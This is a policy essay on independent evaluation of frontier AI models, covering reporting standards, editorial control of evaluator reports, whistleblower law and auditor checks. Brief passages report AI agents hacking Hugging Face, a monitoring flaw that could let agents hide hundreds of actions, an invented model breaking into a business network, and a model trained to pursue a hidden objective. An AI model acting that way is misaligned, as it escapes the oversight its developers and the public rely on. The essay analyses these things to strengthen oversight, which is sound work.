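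Developers also have a legal reason to limit access, since a court could later demand to see what an evaluator finds. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, an American judge ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that allow them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept it, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be worthless. That is true, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers. The uneven risk is one of the better arguments for requiring every large developer to allow assessments.

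When a developer still says no, the evaluator should ask for the reason in writing and then limit its conclusion. Financial auditors routinely give a qualified opinion when a client withholds something important, and no opinion if the gap is large enough. An AI evaluator could write, "We found no attempt to disable monitoring in the 300 records the company selected. The company refused our request to draw our own sample, so we can't say how common such attempts are." The developer can avoid this caveat by granting the request.

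Wijk and colleagues came close to this by listing what they couldn't run, see or verify, and by stating at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement in the text. An evaluator can do the same after a three-day remote test, since it takes a paragraph and requires no extra access from the developer.

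## Reporting results in full

Readers need more than a note on refused access to judge whether an evaluation was fair. If a developer writes in a system card that "testing found no significant increase in risk", that could be true whether it tested carefully for a month or carelessly for an afternoon, and nobody outside the company could tell which.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Here is the same invented result with the important facts put back:

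> From May 3 to 7, an outside evaluator tested checkpoint 14 of our new model, which had been trained not to refuse, on 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. It answered 88 correctly (44%; 95% confidence interval 37% to 51%). Our previous model answered 76 correctly (38%), and 30 virologists averaged 36%. The confidence interval for the 6-point rise is −4 to +16. On April 2, we had decided to add safeguards if the score reached 50%. The evaluator discarded one earlier run because a search tool failed after 60 questions, when the model had 30 right. Two people spent three days on prompts, and the score was still rising at our limit of 100,000 tokens per question. We refused a request for training checkpoints for security reasons. We paid the evaluator $60,000. It accepted three of the four corrections we proposed. We also removed one passage, and the evaluator thinks the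 removal did not affect the conclusion. We trained the model further on May 12, and nobody has tested the version we are releasing.

Each added fact lets the reader check something.

| What a reader needs | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Refusals didn't hold the score down, but customers will get a different checkpoint |
| Every run and exclusion | The discarded run stood at 50%, above the published score, though on 60 questions that gap could easily be chance |
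| Elicitation effort | The score was still rising, so 44% is a lower bound |
| Baselines | Both models beat the experts, so the old model may have been risky already |
| Uncertainty | The interval includes 50%, so the test didn't show that the model is below the threshold |
| Threshold and its date | The developer chose 50% before it saw the score |
| Access refused | No outsider looked at how the skill developed in training |
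| Who paid | The evaluator may want another contract |
| Who edited | The developer and evaluator still disagree on one point, and a reader can ask which |
| Changes after testing | The developer is releasing one model on the strength of a test of another |

The original sentence is true. Chance alone could produce a six-point gap, so the rise is not statistically significant. But a test of this size would detect a true six-point rise only about 23% of the time, if the two models' answers are independent. Five new models in a row could each score six points higher than the last, taking the score from 38% to 68% without any one step being statistically significant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that scores can ratchet up this way when developers compare a model only with other models. Comparing each model with human experts prevents this, because the experts'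 scores stay roughly the same.

### Two reporting standards

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological skills. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on each or a full point for meeting the fuller requirements. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores published only in someone else's paper.

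Several criteria require developers to report facts that can reverse the meaning of a score. The developer must state which scores would count as evidence that a dangerous skill is present or absent. For full credit, it must also state whether it chose those scores before the test. If it tested a version other than the one it released, it must estimate how much the two differ in ability. It must list the safeguards that were running and describe how hard testers tried to get around them. For full credit on elicitation, it must report the tools used, how staff designed the prompts, and the limits on time and tokens. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and highest scores to be the most useful figures in most cases, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

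The criteria also protect developers from false alarms. A report that compares a model with people must state how many people took part, their qualifications and their time limit. For full credit, it must also state what motivated them. Bored or rushed experts do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The last group of criteria covers the judgement that follows the test. The developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. Reporting this takes little effort and would help outsiders judge whether anyone could still have stopped the launch.

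In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. They ask for six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what might have compromised their integrity, and who reviewed the work. They also say auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings throughout.

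The integrity questions cover how the developer found its auditors, what it paid them, what their contracts forbid them to publish, and whether the developer went "opinion shopping" for a lenient one. Staufer and colleagues also want auditors to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training or a new use for the model. Outsiders can keep making such changes after release if anyone can download the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist that includes new safety tests after each major kind of further training, since a modified copy may not keep the original's safety properties.

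The two standards fit together well, because STREAM covers the score and Audit Cards covers the people and money behind it. But neither asks about discarded runs. STREAM asks for the number of runs behind the published figures, so a developer that ran a test five times and kept only the lowest score could truthfully enter "one". Both should ask for every run started and the reason for leaving any out.

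Neither standard measures the quality of the evaluation itself. A report can get full marks on STREAM for clearly describing a bad test, and Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that discloses that nobody reviewed it and gives the reason. That is the right way to score reporting, but a developer shouldn't advertise a high mark as evidence that its model is safe.

### How published reports have done

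One missing detail can hide a real increase in ability. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, when each question had a single right answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to find all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI didn't ignore SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after OpenAI's report, but a reader of that report would have had little reason to suspect that o3 had improved.

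Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each criterion by its best treatment in any of the three reports and found 8 of 23 criteria fully met, 8 partly met and 7 not met. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19.

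All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. However, the reviewers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They also sent their marks to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the marks.

The first version of *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports did reasonably well at describing what the testers evaluated (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Only three gave any details of how the developer chose its auditors or of the auditors' conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about the people who supplied human baselines. None stated when its findings would expire. The average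 scores of four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so the company was able to do far better than it often did.

Later reviews have examined whether outsiders can check developers' claims. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that a reader could directly verify 21% of them from the published information. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test and no access to the set-up. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims on a looser three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support. The 21% and 38.1% figures aren't comparable, because the reviewers used different documents and rules, but in both reviews readers would have to take most claims at least partly on trust.

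Outside testers also leave out details. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a running tally of more than 134,000 benchmark results, finds that 78% lack at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on the length of the model's output. Third parties reported 92% of the results, so they must be responsible for most of the gaps.

A developer can disclose more than its rivals and still report its results too favorably. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly because the company was relatively transparent. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review led by Michael Riegler, concluded that the card overstated how much readers could verify and understated how serious the models' safety regressions were. The reviewers found similar limitations in system cards from OpenAI and Google,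 though Anthropic disclosed more about test questions that might have leaked into training.

Reports on a model can also leave out the product built from it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 AI agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

A system card that places a model below a threshold is only as informative as the safety framework that defines the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure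 them. Some companies had weakened their commitments without logging the changes or giving a reason.

The low scores are partly due to demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from an earlier proposal by members of the same organisation, SaferAI. That proposal borrowed from nuclear power and aviation. They also scored what companies had written, so a company with good habits and a vague document would do badly. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. That standard is achievable, because some company already meets each part of it.

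### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model's safety, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. A short report followed in mid-April. The version that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on June 27, three months after the launch.

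Google's explanation has some merit, since an experimental model keeps changing and a long report on the March version might have been out of date by June. But calling the model experimental did not change what people could do with it. Google could have published two pages of results on launch day, marked as preliminary. Without them, outsiders had no way to check Google's decision to release the model.

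The report that eventually arrived also lacked a crucial comparison with human experts. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of its earlier models, and its chart showed modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Although the virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test, the expert scores still give a very different impression from Google's chart.

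Google has since become more open in some respects. Later in 2025 it published a separate safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Brundage and colleagues cite. In early 2026 it let METR examine non-public evidence about the AI agents it uses internally. To prevent a repeat of the 2025 delay, developers should publish their safety results by the day the public can first use a model, whatever they call the release.

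### Who decides what the public reads

A developer may still control what appears in a report written by outsiders. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by October 8.

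Both companies disputed the description, though their replies confirm part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

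Anthropic's exception for new firms is a mistake. A new firm has the least reputation to rely on and the most to gain from a second contract, so it is the least likely to resist an unwelcome edit. If Anthropic doesn't yet trust a firm with its secrets, it can limit what the firm takes off the premises without claiming the right to approve its conclusions.

Two weeks after the Reuters story, METR and Redwood Research published the results of their summer pilot at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. This arrangement was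 weaker than the one OpenAI had just described to Reuters. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire for a first round of embedded evaluations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

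Under one of the terms, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The term has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken, but it lets OpenAI keep any problem that only its staff know about out of the report. Apollo is allowed to reveal that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and it should do so every time, with as much detail about the subject as the contract allows.

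METR had already shown that a better arrangement can work with four companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. At the top of the public report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can't see what was redacted, so a statement like this from the evaluator is the best substitute.

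Another option is to give a regulator the full report and the public a summary. The regulator can then read the trade secrets and dangerous details that the public can't, and may have the power to act on them. Illinois will also require public summaries. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that, from 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. A summary is the easiest place to leave out bad news, so the evaluator should write it and the regulator should check it against the full report before publication.

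Until regulators can do that everywhere, the evaluator should control the text and the developer should have only a narrow right to redact. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for embedded assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developer approval is acceptable for private advice that nobody will cite as independent assurance, but not for a report that a developer uses to reassure the public.

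### Correcting errors without a veto

Developers should still see a report before it comes out, because a false finding can drive away customers or lead people to abandon a safeguard that works. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitoring system missed 12 of 40 simulated attacks, and the developer produces logs showing that 5 of the 12 set off an alarm in a part of the system the evaluator hadn't seen. The evaluator should check the logs and change the figure to 7. If the developer then asks to replace "missed 7 of 40" with "caught the great majority", the evaluator should refuse, because that change doesn't correct an error.

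A few rules can keep the two apart. The developer has a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to send written corrections, each quoting the sentence it disputes and giving evidence against it. The evaluator decides which corrections to accept. If they still disagree, the developer can add a short reply to the published report so readers can judge for themselves. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes anyway.

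Requests for redaction should go through a separate process, because a company that can't show a finding is wrong may be tempted to call it confidential. The contract should list the permitted grounds, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The published report should give the number of redactions made on each ground. The secrets a company values most can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out, so some disputes are inevitable. Both sides should agree in advance on a third person who can see the disputed passage and settle the matter within days.

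### Details that are dangerous to publish

The strongest reason for withholding parts of a report is that they could help someone do harm. An account of a biological test might reveal which steps in making a weapon a model can help with, and a description of a successful attack on a safeguard could serve as instructions. STREAM lets developers omit such details without losing marks if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement should specify what the party saw and whether it supports the developer's conclusion, because readers learn almost nothing from a line like "We have shared further details with the government."

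Developers can often publish a test question with only a few words blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen and the genetic change hidden. A reader can still see that the model had to write a long laboratory protocol, and how hard the question was compared with the others. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no example question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the test asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning, and those skills pose very different risks.

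For more sensitive material, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests limiting high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements. Restricting who may read a report is safer for accountability, because a broad non-disclosure agreement can hide the finding as well as the dangerous details. An agreement should cover only specific kinds of detail and leave the evaluator free to publish its overall conclusion.

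Evaluators should delay publishing flaws that a developer hasn't fixed yet. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and AI evaluators could do the same. They should keep to the deadline even if the repair is late, unless publication would put people in serious danger. In the meantime, their report should mention that they are withholding a finding.

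Very few of the missing facts in the table are hazardous. The number of discarded runs, the width of a confidence interval and the size of the evaluator's fee would not help a terrorist. When a developer withholds these on safety grounds, readers should assume it has another reason.

Even harmless test questions need protection, because they can leak into training data. Training on them could inflate a model's score, or it could teach the model to fail or refuse those particular questions, which would make it look safer than it is. This risk is a poor reason to withhold a single example, because one question out of 33 is only 3% of the test, and the evaluator can drop it from the scoring next time.

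## Protecting employees and evaluators who raise concerns

If a developer leaves a bad evaluation run out of a system card, outsiders have no reason to suspect that it happened. The engineer who watched the run knows about it, and people involved in the testing would also know if the developer cut it short to meet a launch date.

Months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites this account from The New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the hack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Detection is easier in a replay because the engineers know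 what they are looking for, but the result suggests that the two employees had spotted a problem OpenAI could have fixed.

### Where a concern can go

In the invented example, a developer's model broke into a business's network in three of eight runs, but the system card reported only the five failed attempts. An engineer at the developer notices the omission.

An employee with a concern would first go to whoever leads on safety. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to be formally accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings, and the same person could be accountable for responding to employees' concerns. But this person may have approved the system card, or may lack the authority to delay a launch. If the employee hears nothing, she has some help from California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that the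 governor signed in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to offer an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, and to give whoever made a report monthly updates.

Concerns go next to the board or a safety committee. Under SB 53, the company must share these anonymous reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the report accuses. On a quarterly schedule, directors could learn of a problem with one model after the next had come out. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The law also doesn't require directors to act on the reports. A company should send any concern about a pending release to its safety committee within days, and the committee should have the power to hold the release.

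If the board does nothing, the engineer can go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. She should therefore report any legal violation she can find, such as a misleading system card, along with the danger. For outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest a contract that lets the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a named government body in exceptional cases. They concede that developers may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

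As a last resort, employees can turn to the public, which has no duty to respond but can apply pressure quickly. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". That July, employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests reached The Washington Post. Five lawmakers soon wrote to the company about them, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

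SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop safety staff from taking certain concerns to the authorities or their superiors, but not contracts that stop them from talking to journalists. Employees who go public therefore still take the greatest risk.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that the company's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

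According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages on the Signal app to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

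Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

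Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI apparently gave a different reason for dismissing Wang. She says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, through access she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

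On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. In a passage that thezvi quotes, they also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

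OpenAI replied the next day that the three fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in the letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

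In these statements, OpenAI didn't say what the information was, who received it or which rule the researchers broke. Nobody has publicly established who spoke to The Information, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to it. Both sides may be partly right, because a company can fire a troublesome employee for a real breach that it would have forgiven in someone else. The public evidence doesn't settle whether this was retaliation.

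The firings raise doubts about OpenAI's process. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the people it was firing. If the researchers are right that they got no written explanation, they had no proper chance to answer the accusation.

The dismissals could weaken future evaluations even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him and the others that they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, embedded evaluators will learn less.

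On October 29, the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. METR has since hired Greenblatt. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR, but that hasn't happened so far. METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16.

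Those agreements make the request for clear rules more urgent, because more OpenAI employees will now deal with evaluators. Anthropic has given its staff a usable rule, which is to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), which the company says have a high risk of leaking. That exception covers the subject of OpenAI's leak investigation, so a clear rule can protect a developer's secrets as well as its employees.

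### What the law protects

SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees". The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large.

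Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of the law to the authorities. This matters more for unfair evaluations, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that a system card contains such a statement can tell the Attorney General. However, amendments to the bill exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

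The rules on proof favour employees. A worker must first show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can also order temporary relief and must consider whether the firing would scare other employees into silence. Without such rules, retaliation is very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

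The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 11 minutes. Damages from an employee's lawsuit are a stronger deterrent.

The three OpenAI researchers would probably have a stronger case under SB 53 for their warnings inside the company than for their chats with Greenblatt. Balesni, for example, says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. That would help him only if the warning contributed to his dismissal and he had reasonable cause to believe either that the danger was catastrophic as the law defines it or that OpenAI had broken the law.

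SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Developers often use contractors for safety testing, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see a test go wrong.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements currently discourage people from taking concerns to the federal government. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The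 Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take office in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Sharing records with an authorised evaluator

Suppose the engineer gives the records of the three missing runs to an evaluator her company has invited to work in its offices, and the company then fires the engineer for mishandling confidential data.

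SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect her for telling the evaluator about the missing runs. According to FindLaw's text of the law, it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over her, and other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. The evaluator is none of these, even though the company authorised the evaluation and asked the evaluator to look for exactly this sort of problem. She would have been protected if she had reported the missing runs to the state's Attorney General, provided she had reasonable cause to believe the system card broke the law.

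Suppose she reports the runs to the Attorney General on Monday, gives the records to the evaluator on Tuesday and is fired on Friday. She would argue that the company fired her for the report, and the company would say it fired her for sharing the records. If it had a clear written rule against sharing such records and had fired others for breaking it, the company might well win. If it had told staff to cooperate with the evaluator but left the limits vague, it would struggle to meet the high standard of proof, though such vague rules can still frighten employees into silence.

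The evaluator is in an even weaker position. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for making a report or for taking part in a government investigation. The developer could end the evaluator's access. An individual evaluator could also face pressure from an employer that wants to keep the developer's goodwill, which is why Charnock and colleagues want protection against retaliation by both the developer and the employer.

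The federal bill would help a freelance tester working under contract, but it wouldn't clearly fix the engineer's problem. Legisletter's summary lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss as recipients of protected reports. Staff of an unpaid evaluator such as METR might not count as contractors.

Lawmakers could close much of the gap by extending the list of protected recipients to any evaluator or auditor the developer has engaged. They could exclude a few categories of information, such as model weights and architectures, that employees would have to take to a regulator instead. Developers can already promise in the evaluation contract not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, and tell every employee what that scope is.

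### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Researchers who test a chatbot without a contract risk having the company close their accounts or threaten to sue. To find out whether the chatbot will help someone build a weapon, they have to ask it for help, and the company may be unable to tell them from a real attacker. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of "safe harbour" for people who test AI in good faith. Charnock and colleagues summarise these as a legal safe harbour, which would protect testers from reprisals in court, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspension.

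Computer security offers a precedent for protecting outside evaluators. America's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations publish a policy for researchers who look for flaws, treat good-faith work under it as authorised, and promise not to take legal action over it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October wanted similar protections for people who test AI. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law also needed to protect testing for problems such as discrimination and harmful output, which aren't security flaws. He added that examples of researchers being deterred would help make the case, which suggests such examples were still scarce.

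Since then, the most visible progress has been Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with the few evaluators they have chosen to give inside access. Even in such contracts, a safe harbour probably isn't standard yet, since Charnock and colleagues were still recommending one in 2026. The agreements do nothing for researchers with ordinary accounts, such as graduate students.

The main objection to a wider safe harbour is that criminals could use it as cover. Someone who wanted instructions for a nerve agent could claim to be testing the filters, and a company that had promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate to cut them off. The risk is real, but its size depends on how the company words the promise. Charnock and colleagues would protect only good-faith testing that follows agreed methods, stays within an authorised scope and leads to a report through an agreed process.

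For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could also require researchers to register beforehand, use a separate, closely monitored account, and stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails. They can show this without collecting complete instructions for causing harm. These conditions would be excessive for someone checking whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, so the rules should depend on how much harm the test could do.

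A company's promise binds only that company. If a researcher's test leads an AI agent to break into another firm's servers, that firm can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges. Researchers should therefore run such tests only on systems they have permission to attack.

Registration would defeat the purpose of secretly checking the model on sale through an ordinary customer account. Developers should instead protect such low-risk testing with a standing public policy that applies to everyone.

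## Checking the auditors

Protection from retaliation helps honest evaluators publish bad news, but it doesn't prevent careless work. A bank that buys an AI model because an outside auditor approved the developer's safeguards can't see either the auditor's logs or the developer's, so someone has to check the auditor on the bank's behalf. There are four main ways to do this.

| Check | How it works | Bad audits it catches | Bad audits it misses |
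|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The auditor files its name, methods and qualifications with the state, and people can complain about it | Work by a firm the state has already struck off | Poor work by a firm with tidy paperwork |
| Accreditation | An expert body examines the auditor's staff and methods before granting a title | Work by a team without the necessary skills | Lazy or slanted work by a team that has them |
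| Inspection of files | Inspectors read the records of finished audits | Skipped steps, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Invented evidence that looks right |
| Repeating tests | A second team reruns a sample of the tests | Invented or lucky results | Weak tests, if the second team copies the set-up |

Registration is the cheapest and weakest check on auditors. It makes them easy to find and gives people somewhere to send complaints, but an auditor can register without any skill at testing AI.

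Accreditation is a check on auditors' skill, and international standards for it already exist. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and certification companies check whether a client complies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification companies, including what their auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can then check the certification company. Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for assessing risk, but it is no evidence about whether a particular model can help someone make a virus.

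ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, is a closer fit for evaluators who run tests. It requires a laboratory to validate its methods, evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements and monitor its performance against that of other laboratories. Chemists can check their performance with samples of known contents, and AI evaluators could make an equivalent. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams that didn't know what the aim was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, didn't.

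An accreditor could set every applicant a test like this. The test would show what a team can do when it knows it is being graded, which may be better than what it does for a paying client on a tight deadline. Gujarat's regulator recertified its pollution auditors every two years, but they still passed plants that exceeded the pollution limit.

An inspector who reads the files can catch that kind of failure. If an auditor reports that a developer's staff review every alert from their monitoring system, but the file contains only an interview with the manager in charge, an inspector would notice within an hour. But the inspector has to choose the right file. If an auditor does 20 audits a year and two are bad, an inspector who reads four at random has only a 37% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. So few auditors work inside the leading AI developers, however, that a regulator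 could read every file.

Repeating a test can mean several things, and the versions that take more work catch more. Recalculating a score from saved logs exposes arithmetic errors and unexplained exclusions. Rerunning the original code on a saved copy of the model can also expose fabricated logs. Only a new team that builds its own set-up can expose weak elicitation.

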